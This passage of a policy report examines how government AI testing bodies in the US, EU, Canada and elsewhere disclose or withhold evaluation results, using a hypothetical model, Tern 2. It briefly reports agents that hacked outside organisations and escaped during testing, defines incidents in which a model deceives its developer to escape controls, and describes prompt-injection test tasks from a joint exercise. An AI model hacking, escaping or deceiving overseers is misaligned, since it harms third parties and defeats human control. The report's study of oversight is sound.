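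The Supreme Court rejected that test by six votes to three. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. Justice Breyer, writing for the three justices who dissented in part, would also have required that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's business.

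*Argus Leader* matters less for voluntary AI testing than for information that companies must supply, which was easier to obtain before the decision. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many FOIA cases, had already adopted a similar rule for voluntarily supplied information in 1992. That case was also about safety. A nuclear industry group had given a regulator reports on incidents at power plants, and the court let the regulator keep them secret.

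Agencies must also still show harm to withhold records. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York ruled, in a case about drug trial records, that the 2016 amendment requires an agency to foresee harm to the supplier's commercial or financial interests. Other judges have treated the loss of confidentiality itself as sufficient harm.

### A request for the American tests of Tern 2

Suppose Larkfield lends Tern 2 to CAISI under a promise of confidentiality. Anything Larkfield supplied, such as a description of its new filter, would meet the *Argus Leader* test because of that promise and the company's own secrecy. Officials would also have to be careful about publishing it voluntarily, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for them to disclose such material without legal authority.

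Exemption 4 does not cover CAISI's own measurements, because it applies only to information that came from outside the government. As in Britain, the case for withholding them weakens once the model is on sale. No court appears to have ruled on such a request, so the table gives likely outcomes after the launch.

| Part of the finding | CAISI's unclassified test | The NSA's classified test |
|---|---|---|
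| That a test took place | Probably release | Refuse to confirm or deny |
| Which model | Probably release | Refuse to confirm or deny |
| The headline result | Probably release, unless a research agreement protects it | Withhold |
| The method | Release an outline; live tasks are uncertain | Withhold |
| The exact weaknesses | Withhold if officials classify them or they reveal Larkfield's secrets | Withhold |
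| What the developer changed | Withhold what Larkfield supplied in confidence | Withhold |

It is unclear whether CAISI could withhold test tasks that are still in use, because FOIA has no exemption designed for them. CAISI might have to classify the tasks or show that they contain a company's secrets.

Whether a record becomes public can therefore depend more on which agency holds it than on what it contains. If the government moved all hacking tests from CAISI to the NSA, a score for Tern 2 that would probably be public now would almost certainly be secret. CAISI staff who move to the White House could also find that their new work is less open to the public. Kratsios's science office is subject to FOIA, but the President's immediate staff are not.

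### Lawsuits and bills

The Protect Democracy Project's suit over the White House's voluntary framework is the only known lawsuit over American AI testing. There appears to be no published ruling on a request for CAISI's agreements with developers.

Congress could shield information that companies give CAISI by passing a statute that brings the information under FOIA's Exemption 3. Any such statute passed since 2009 must cite that exemption explicitly. Congress does not appear to have passed one for CAISI.

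The Congressional Research Service identifies two proposals that would change testing itself. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain AI systems before deployment. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would set out frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing. Even if testing became compulsory, companies could still keep much of the required information secret under *Argus Leader*, just as they can with information they volunteer.

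## Does the European Union's compulsory system disclose more?

AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The European Union's AI Act instead makes developers of general-purpose models answer to the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive). The Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses access. Officials can learn a great deal this way, but the public learns far less, because the Act requires officials to protect what they learn and contains no general duty to publish evaluation results.

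### The powers that apply now

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. In July 2026, shortly before the Commission's powers were due to start, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's main duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It did not delay the powers over general-purpose models, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. The amended timetable is in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

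| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties of developers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Officials' duty of confidentiality | 2 August 2025 |
| Power to demand documents, evaluate models and fine their developers | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Main duties for high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

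The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require a developer to supply the documents that the Act makes it keep, and any other information needed to check its compliance.

The AI Office's power to test models is narrower. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. AISI can test any model that a developer will lend it, even if it has no reason to suspect a problem.

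Once the European Commission orders access, it can ask for almost everything. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers it runs on and any level of access that the developer gives its own staff. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging. AISI can get such terms only by negotiating for them.

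A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Larkfield's maximum fine would be €15 million if its turnover were €200 million, and €60 million if its turnover were €2 billion. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

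The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. She did not say which companies had received the requests, and five leading developers did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked.

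In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as under scrutiny after their agents hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents both companies volunteered were insufficient. A British official who wanted more could only ask again. But the public learned the companies' names from a news outlet, much as the British public learned that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1.

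### One safety report, from the developer to the public

Most of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from its developer. The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is for developers of models with systemic risk. Most of the relevant companies have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The others must show compliance in another way.

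If Larkfield had signed, it would have to write a safety report on Tern 2 before launching it in the EU. The report would describe the model, the risks Larkfield had looked for, the results of its tests, its safeguards and its reasons for thinking the model safe enough to release. The AI Office should receive it by the launch. Larkfield could take up to 15 more working days if it sent an interim version first and the Office thought the company was acting in good faith.

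| Who | What they see of Larkfield's safety report |
|---|---|
| AI Office | The whole report |
| The EU's scientific panel of independent experts | Documents that the Commission obtains at the panel's request |
| Outside experts appointed to evaluate Tern 2 | Whatever they need for the evaluation, in confidence |
| Companies that build products on Tern 2 | Separate technical documentation, not the safety report |
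| European Parliament | No copy under the Act |
| Public | A summary, in some circumstances |

The scientific panel can warn the AI Office about dangerous models, but it can't demand Larkfield's documents directly. Under the rules reproduced by SpringLex (2025), it has to ask the Office, which considers whether the request is necessary and takes account of trade secrets.

Under the Code, Larkfield has to publish a summary only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must outline the test results and the safeguards, but Larkfield can leave out details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a summary if Tern 2 is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the full process.

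Larkfield initially decides whether a summary is necessary, and it writes any summary itself. A reader might learn that Tern 2 did well on hacking tasks and that Larkfield had added a filter, but not whether the company had played down a bad result. The AI Office could compare the summary with the full report and object, but readers would have to trust it to do so. Publishing the technical documentation is only recommended, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

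The system does better on incidents. Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the Code gives them five days to report a serious cyber-security breach involving a model. Euractiv reported earlier in the summer that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act of the attack on Hugging Face. Britain has no such rule for AI developers. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers an agent that escapes during testing, and the reports go to officials, not the public.

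### What officials must keep confidential

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations, legal proceedings, national security and classified information. An earlier directive sets out exceptions for trade secrets, such as when a whistleblower exposes wrongdoing in the public interest. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* gives the full text of the article.

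Article 78 may cover more of a finding than section 41 of the British Freedom of Information Act, which generally doesn't cover an authority's own results. It applies to information "obtained in carrying out their tasks", which could include a score that the AI Office measured itself. But it doesn't make every such score secret, because officials have to protect particular interests, such as trade secrets, and a score that any customer could reproduce is hardly a trade secret.

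Officials must also delete the data they collect once they no longer need it. This is sensible, because a store of developers' secrets would attract spies. But a journalist who waits for an investigation to end before asking for the evidence might find that some of it has been deleted.

Article 78 allows some disclosure. Authorities can still issue warnings, and the Commission can exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under a suitable agreement. AISI might not qualify because it is not a regulator.

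In formal proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can also publish information that a company calls confidential if there is an "overriding interest" in disclosure. It must tell the company first and allow a week for objections. If Larkfield objected, the Commission could issue a reasoned decision and release the information at least a week later. Larkfield could therefore delay publication and challenge the decision in court, but it could not veto the release.

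### Requests under Regulation 1049/2001

The EU's equivalent of a freedom of information law is Regulation 1049/2001. It gives EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, a right to documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from others. A British journalist in London without an EU passport has no such right, although the Commission may choose to answer. The Commission has 15 working days to reply, or 30 in exceptional cases. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions.

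| Exception | Can the public interest override it? | Possible use for Tern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public security, defence and international relations | No | Prompts that defeat the safeguards |
| Commercial interests | Yes | A description of Larkfield's new filter |
| Inspections, investigations and audits | Yes | Evidence from an open inquiry into Larkfield |
| The institution's own decision-making | Yes | An official's draft assessment |

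Officials must release any part of a document that no exception covers, so they would normally have to review Larkfield's safety report passage by passage. But in some kinds of cases, EU courts let the Commission presume, without examining each document, that disclosure would do harm. In 2014 the Court of Justice allowed this for cartel investigation files, after the energy company EnBW had asked for one.

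The court took a different view of medicines in 2020, when PTC Therapeutics tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a clinical trial report. It held that the agency did not have to presume the report was confidential, and that the company should have shown how releasing particular passages would harm it. A safety report on an AI model partly resembles both kinds of document, because it contains evidence about a product that people use, as a trial report does, and the AI Office may also need it for an investigation.

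A dispute over the social network X suggests how the Commission might respond. A journalist asked for the risk assessment that X had written about itself under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission refused, arguing that release could undermine its investigation of X and harm the company's commercial interests, according to MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026). X later published a redacted version.

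The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that the Commission should have assessed the report individually. She recommended the widest possible access, perhaps including passages that X had redacted, according to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*. The Commission did not follow her recommendations. On 7 May 2026, about 20 months after her office opened the inquiry, she confirmed a finding of maladministration, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. Her findings are not binding, so the journalist still did not get the document.

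Larkfield's report would be harder to obtain than X's. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish their risk reports eventually, so X could not expect permanent secrecy. The AI Act has no such rule for safety reports, and the Commission could argue that a presumption of secrecy is more justified for those reports.

The courts have also considered publicly funded AI research, in a case about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tried to detect lies told by travellers at borders. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sought documents about the project. In 2021 the General Court overturned part of the refusal but accepted that commercial interests could protect much of the material. It thought the project's duty to publicise its results met much of the public's interest in them. The Court of Justice rejected Breyer's appeal in 2023. The General Court's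 reasoning helps a requester less if nobody has a duty to publish results, as with an AI Office evaluation.

Even requests about less sensitive subjects can take a long time. In December 2025 a researcher asked the AI Office who had contributed to the Code of Practice and what they had said. The Commission extended its deadline, missed the new one, and in February asked him to limit his request to 15 documents. He pointed out that the regulation contains no such limit. The European Ombudsman's *Annual report 2025* states that EU institutions still need to handle requests more promptly and consistently.

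### What the Commission must report

The Commission has firmer reporting duties than AISI, but they concern how the system works, not what officials find out about particular models. Under *Article 112* of the AI Act, it must report by August 2028 to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. It must also review the whole Act by August 2029 and assess its enforcement by August 2031. The article requires the Commission to publish the 2029 review, but includes no such requirement for the report on the AI Office.

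The Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list would show which models face the strictest rules, but not whether the AI Office had tested them.

The Digital Omnibus added a stronger duty for AI systems, the finished products built on models. When the AI Office finds that a product under its supervision breaks the rules, or when it makes a company's promises binding, it must publish the decision with the company's name, the main content and any penalty. The Act has no matching rule for fines on model developers. If the Office penalised Larkfield over a chatbot built on Tern 2, it would have to publish the decision, but the Act would not require this if the problem were Tern 2 itself. The Commission may still publish decisions to fine model developers, and its procedural rules let companies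 identify business secrets in them first.

So far the Commission has been more open about its methods than about individual companies. It has published the Code, its rules for evaluations and an explanation of its enforcement powers. On 11 September 2026 a spokesman warned that the Commission could withdraw or even recall models, but it would not say which versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Its annual report on access to documents, *Application in 2025 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (European Commission, 2026), covers requests to the whole Commission. Members of the European Parliament can put questions to the Commission, which must reply but can cite confidentiality.

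### Does compulsion remove the commercial reason for secrecy?

Compulsion removes part of the case for secrecy. The AI Office has much less reason than AISI to fear losing access to the next model if it publishes a bad result, because a developer that refuses access can be fined. But a description of Larkfield's filter is just as useful to a rival whether Larkfield volunteered it or the Commission demanded it. Larkfield may even have a better claim to protection if the Commission demanded it, since Larkfield had no choice.

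The AI Office also wants companies to cooperate. The Commission describes private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice, and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. *Recital 167* of the Act justifies confidentiality partly by the need for "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. Officials who rely on private dialogue with companies have a similar reason to be discreet.

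Developers also keep some bargaining power. The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025), so a company could avoid many of its duties by not offering a model in Europe. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations at first, and a restricted launch like this might leave the AI Office with less access than a voluntary partner would have. The EU might also hesitate to publish a damaging result for fear that the developer would withdraw its model from Europe, even though the EU would no longer need the developer's consent to test it.

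A regulator with compulsory powers may also need to keep evidence confidential while it decides whether a company broke the law, a reason for secrecy that AISI seldom has. The Commission made this argument about X. It is a good reason to delay disclosure, but it weakens once the investigation ends.

None of this justifies withholding the main result of a test after a model has gone on sale. AISI published its evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after the launch. If the AI Office had run the same test under Article 92, the Act would not have required it to publish anything.

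## What do other national AI safety bodies report?

AISI and CAISI are the bodies known to test unreleased models regularly. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. The AI safety bodies in Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and France are best known for research on how to test models, mostly done on models that were already available. They therefore have less secret information to protect than AISI, and less to tell the public about the newest models.

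### Canada divides the work

The federal innovation department leads the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), which has the same initials as the American centre. The institute also relies on the National Research Council, a government research agency, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that funds academics. The government side runs projects that serve its own priorities, including joint tests with other countries, while CIFAR pays Canadian and foreign researchers to study questions they choose.

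This division affects what becomes public, because CIFAR's academics, like AISI's grant holders, have good reason to publish, while officials decide what to release from government projects. Some of the grants fund research on disclosure itself. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that projects could receive up to $700,000 to study long-term problems, such as how developers, users and regulators could tell one another about weaknesses in AI systems.

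The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, lists the institute's memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, and its $1 million partnership with AISI on alignment research. It is unclear whether the institute tests Cohere's models before release.

In *Anthropic gives Canada’s national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model*, Reevely and Osman (2026) name the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security as one of the new users of Anthropic's restricted model in June 2026. Global News (2026) reported that the government had joined Project Glasswing, in which organisations use Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems. The centre is part of Canada's electronic intelligence agency, so it has more to keep secret than a research institute. It also received Mythos as a user, not an evaluator, so nobody would expect it to publish an assessment.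 Canada's safety institute may also have had access, but ministers did not mention it in these reports.

People in Canada can request government records under the Access to Information Act. Officials must normally withhold confidential commercial information that a company supplied, but they can't use that exemption to withhold the results of product tests the government carried out, unless someone outside government paid for the tests as a service. The British Freedom of Information Act has no such rule. When Canadian officials release such results, they must also explain in writing how they did the tests.

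Suppose the Canadian institute had tested Larkfield's fictional model, Tern 2. No court appears to have decided whether an AI model counts as a product. If it does, officials could not withhold Tern 2's score on the hacking tasks to protect Larkfield's sales. They could keep tasks that are still in use secret, because the Act protects test procedures if disclosure would spoil the results of particular tests. They could probably also withhold the prompts that defeat Tern 2's safeguards, since another exemption covers the vulnerabilities of computer systems.

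The rule on product tests does not cover preliminary tests that officials run to develop a testing method. This could be a large gap, because AI testing is so new that officials could describe much of it as developing methods.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute has recommended more openness than the Act requires. Its paper *What information should AI evaluators share?*, posted in July 2026, advises evaluators to make maximum transparency their default. It recommends that they disclose at least the purpose and method of a test, the model tested and its settings, how uncertain the results are, and any conflict of interest. It also recommends that they withhold dangerous datasets, techniques for attacking models, and a large share of the test questions.

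In the post's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 74% to 89%. Another model that answers 87 correctly may therefore be no better. An institute that published the two scores without the intervals could mislead buyers even though both figures were accurate.

MPs and journalists can use this advice, written by a government body, as a standard for judging what other institutes publish. It is not binding, even on the Canadian institute.

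### South Korea, Japan, Singapore, Australia and France

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, provides for an AI safety institute, giving the institute a statutory basis that AISI still lacks. It is unclear whether the Act or the rules made under it require the institute to report its findings. A statutory basis alone would not guarantee such reporting, as ARIA's annual report shows.

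Japan's institute began in a supporting role. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes the institute's description of its work as conducting surveys, examining evaluation methods and creating standards. An institute with that role can publish nearly everything it does, and Japan's released a guide to red-teaming in 2024. It is not clear whether the institute has since begun to test unreleased models.

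The Singapore AI Safety Institute has published its testing work in unusual detail. It uses Moonshot, a Singaporean software platform, to run joint tests, and has put a full technical report, *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”*, on its website. It has also published guidance on testing a complete AI system, such as a customer service assistant, and not only the model inside it.

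Australia took part in international tests before it had its own institute. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) credits researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency, with providing technical expertise for an exercise in early 2025. The new institute's May 2026 memorandum with AISI could give Australian officials access to unpublished AISI findings, but it does not entitle the Australian public to see them.

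France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) brings together existing public bodies and is not a separate legal entity, so a request for a test record would have to go to whichever body held it. In published advice for evaluators with little time or money, INESIA recommends first working out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Asking which decision the information will inform would also help officials decide what to publish. For example, a hospital choosing between two models needs to know which one has weaker safeguards, but not how to defeat them.

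France, Australia, Japan and South Korea have national laws on access to official records, but it is unclear how those laws would apply to a test of a company's unreleased model. The position in Singapore is not established.

### The international network

These six countries belong to a network with Britain, the United States, Kenya and the European Union. The members set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK government announced that Britain would coordinate it. Germany and India are not members in their own right, and it is unclear what their bodies must report.

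The network's members agree that tests should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, posted in February 2026. Evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to reproduce the results. But the members left open what information evaluators should share and what they should withhold. The Canadian institute wrote its post to help answer that question, and the other members have not adopted it as a rule.

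In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests that a computer can run and mark, and suggests keeping questions or answers private. It leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of agents, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results. Members would also find it hardest to agree on what to publish in these areas.

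The network has published three joint testing exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined all three and found no later one. The first, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For the second, in February 2025, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. The institutes named these models, all of which are open-weight, but did not name the models they tested in the third exercise.

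### The July 2025 exercise on AI agents

Nine members took part in the third exercise: Singapore, Britain, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the EU's AI Office. The United States did not, although the Australian Government lists it as attending the network's meeting in Vancouver that month. The hacking tests nevertheless used software that CAISI had published.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests. Singapore led the first, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the second, on hacking. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as a third leader, but Seah and colleagues do not.

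In the tests on fraud and leaks, two models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and file search. The tasks were of three kinds:

| Task | Example | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful request | Find a fake passport | Refuse |
| A harmless request with a hidden harmful instruction | Read a file that tells the agent to send away the user's private data | Ignore the instruction |
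| A harmless request that could go wrong | Post messages from a file, one of which contains a password | Leave out the password or ask the user |

Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people who knew the languages checked the results.

The agents did badly, with Model A passing about 46% of the tasks on average and Model B about 23%. In the previous exercise, which tested conversation rather than tool use, the highest pass rates were about 99%, though the tasks and models were different. Technical failures also lowered the scores, because an agent that could not complete a harmless task was sometimes marked as failing even if it did no harm. With 156 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

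The automated judges were unreliable too. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that relied on automated judges alone could therefore publish a misleading safety score, especially for those languages.

In the hacking tests, British, Australian and EU staff ran two open-source models on two public problem sets of 40 and 79 tasks. They changed one setting at a time to see how much each affected the score. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, made almost no difference. South Korea ran its own tests in the fraud and leaks part and found that larger models usually behaved more safely than smaller ones, with one exception.

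Seah and colleagues list all 70 contributors but identify the models only by letter. The institutes were mainly studying how to test agents, so they had some reason not to encourage product comparisons based on small samples. But this is a weak reason to hide the names of open-weight models, which no access agreement protects. A warning about the sample size would have reduced most of the risk.

The missing model names make at least one error harder to resolve. The hacking tests included a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. In the full report, Seah and colleagues write that Model E's performance fell at higher temperatures and that Model F was barely affected. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary, reverses the two models. The full report's detailed analysis suggests that the error is in the summary.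 If readers knew which models these were, they could run them and check.

The institutes were much more open about their methods. They published a summary in July 2025, when the network met in Vancouver, and Singapore later released the full report. The full report lists where the tasks came from, defines a pass and a failure for each kind of task, and explains errors in the translations and the simulated tools. Outsiders can learn more about how the tests worked from this report than from many of AISI's own posts, but they can't use it to choose a safer model.

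### Does cooperation make institutes more open?

Cooperation could easily make institutes more secretive. Suppose each of nine institutes can block publication of a finding, and each has a 10% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If the institutes test released models with public questions, each one's chance of objecting might fall to 1%, which would raise the chance of publication to about 91%. It isn't known whether members of the network have such a veto, but they have mostly chosen material that nobody would have much reason to block.

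The institutes' choice of material explains what they published better than a general tendency towards openness or secrecy. They could disclose their methods in detail because they had used public benchmarks and simulated tools. The main omission is the names of the models. AISI was not naming the models in its own posts in mid-2025, so the third exercise may have followed the practice of a more guarded member, but no public document identifies who asked for anonymity. A year later, AISI and CAISI named the Chinese model Kimi K3 in their own joint assessment, so cooperation does not always lead to anonymity.

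Adan and colleagues found that Singapore and Britain helped lead all three testing exercises and ran models in each, but found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. An institute that doesn't run the tests itself depends on another country for its results and would find it hard to publish a competing account. Adan and colleagues caution that the records may leave out some work and don't show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles.

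Governments are likely to share more sensitive information through other channels. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that Britain and the United States should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced in October, provides for "sensitive reporting" through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Kenya are not members. Britain and Canada are also exploring coordinated tests but have not committed to any.

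When governments share information in confidence, the more guarded one usually decides whether it is released. Under Canada's Access to Information Act, officials must refuse to release what a foreign government gave them in confidence, unless that government agrees or has already published it. If AISI sent Canada its unpublished report on Tern 2 in confidence, a Canadian requester could not obtain it, even if Canada's institute wanted to release it. If the Canadian institute ran its own test of Tern 2, AISI's terms would not cover the result. Countries that want to be more open than their allies therefore need to be able to run their own tests.

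### The bodies compared

In this table, "not established" means the point is unresolved, not that the body has no duty to disclose or keeps its work secret.

| Body | Legal form | Tests unreleased models? | Duty in statute to report findings | Information law | Example of what it has published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Part of the Cabinet Office | Yes, if developers agree | None apparent | Freedom of Information Act 2000 | Hacking tests of GPT-6.2 Astra |
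| CAISI (US) | Part of NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Yes, if developers agree | None apparent | Freedom of Information Act | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Not established; it can order access to models under the AI Act | The Commission must report on how the Act works, not on each test | Regulation 1049/2001 | Code of Practice for developers |
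| Canada | Led by the innovation department, with the National Research Council and CIFAR | Not established | Not established | Access to Information Act, for the government side | Advice on what evaluators should disclose |
| South Korea | The AI Basic Act provides for an institute; exact form not established | Not established | Not established | National law exists; how it applies is not established | Tests of how model size affects safety, in the July 2025 exercise |
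| Japan | Not established | Not established | Not established | National law exists; how it applies is not established | Guide to red-teaming |
| Singapore | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Full report on the July 2025 exercise |
| Australia | Not established | Not established | Not established | National law exists; how it applies is not established | Summary of the July 2025 exercise |
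| France | Group of existing public bodies | Not established | Not established | National law exists; how it applies is not established | Advice on testing with limited resources |

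## Which arrangements could protect secrets and still give the public an account?

Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have a legal duty to publish what its tests find, and the EU's AI Office has none for individual tests. But other public bodies have long had to account for secret work, and AI companies have recently begun to give outside evaluators access on partly public terms. Governments could adapt five of these arrangements to a test of Tern 2, Larkfield's hypothetical model. The arrangements differ mainly in who reads the full results and who decides what to withhold from the public.

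### Publish in stages

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports each flaw to the maker and gives it 90 days to fix the problem. If the maker meets the deadline, Google publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise Google normally publishes when the 90 days run out. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it also announces the company, the product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw. This early notice gives attackers little help, because almost all software has flaws and the notice doesn't reveal where this one is.

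AISI could not name Tern 2 so early without revealing Larkfield's launch. It could give Larkfield all six parts of the finding in March, including the two dangerous sequences of prompts. It could then name the model publicly after its launch in April, and publish the score, an outline of the method and the number of weaknesses in June. It would keep the prompts secret until they had stopped working on other companies' models too. The public would eventually get most of the six parts.

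A disclosure deadline can expire before a repair is ready. In January 2015 Google disclosed a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the repair, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google then added a 14-day grace period. Makers can also need far longer than 90 days when a flaw affects many products. Researchers told chip makers in June 2017 about Spectre, a weakness in most modern processors, and the public learned of it in January 2018. A sequence of prompts that works on several companies' models is more like Spectre than an ordinary software bug, because it also affects many products.

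AISI would also find it harder to enforce a deadline than Google's Project Zero does. Project Zero mostly studies products that it can buy or download, so an angry company can't stop it from examining the next version. But AISI depends on Larkfield for access to Tern 3. If AISI set its own deadlines, it would be under pressure to extend them for the companies whose models it most wanted to see.

### Pool the results and make the report compulsory

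California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The Act exempts those reports from the state's public records law, but the office must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cyber security, public safety or national security.

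Developers have had to report incidents since January 2026, but the yearly report isn't required until 1 January 2027, so nobody can yet judge how informative it will be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the handling of incident information as one of the choices California faces in implementing the Act, and argues that the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks.

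The Act's narrow definition of an incident is one reason to worry about this. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The definition also covers catastrophic harm and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 hurt nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it in California unless it involved that kind of deception.

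A similar law in Britain could require AISI to report each year how many models it had tested and what it had found overall. Ministers could no longer stop such reports quietly, as they could stop the voluntary Trends Report. But buyers still could not compare models. If AISI reported that it had tested 15 models from five companies, found 40 serious weaknesses and confirmed repairs to 34, buyers would not know whether the other six were spread across all five companies' models or were all in Tern 2.

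Anonymity also offers little protection when so few companies build frontier models. If California's report describes an incident that newspapers have already covered, readers will know which developer was responsible. Anonymity would then protect only the companies whose incidents the public did not already know about.

### Let cleared legislators read the full results

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), made up of nine MPs and peers, oversees Britain's intelligence agencies. The Prime Minister nominates the members and Parliament appoints them. They take evidence in secret and can read classified papers, though ministers can withhold some material from them. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the ISC must send each report to the Prime Minister before it goes to Parliament. After consulting the committee, the Prime Minister can require it to remove anything that would harm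 the agencies' work. The ISC must then disclose that it has removed something, and it marks each gap with asterisks.

The ISC's report on Russia shows how much a report can still disclose after this process. It revealed that MI5 had initially answered the committee's request for written evidence on interference in the Brexit referendum with six lines of text, and that the government had not properly looked for such interference. Both facts embarrassed the government, but neither exposed a source or a method. Asterisks elsewhere marked where the committee knew more than it could publish.

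It also shows that a Prime Minister can control when a report is published. The ISC sent the report to Boris Johnson on 17 October 2019, and he did not clear it until after the general election on 12 December. The committee then had no members until the following July, so the public waited nine months.

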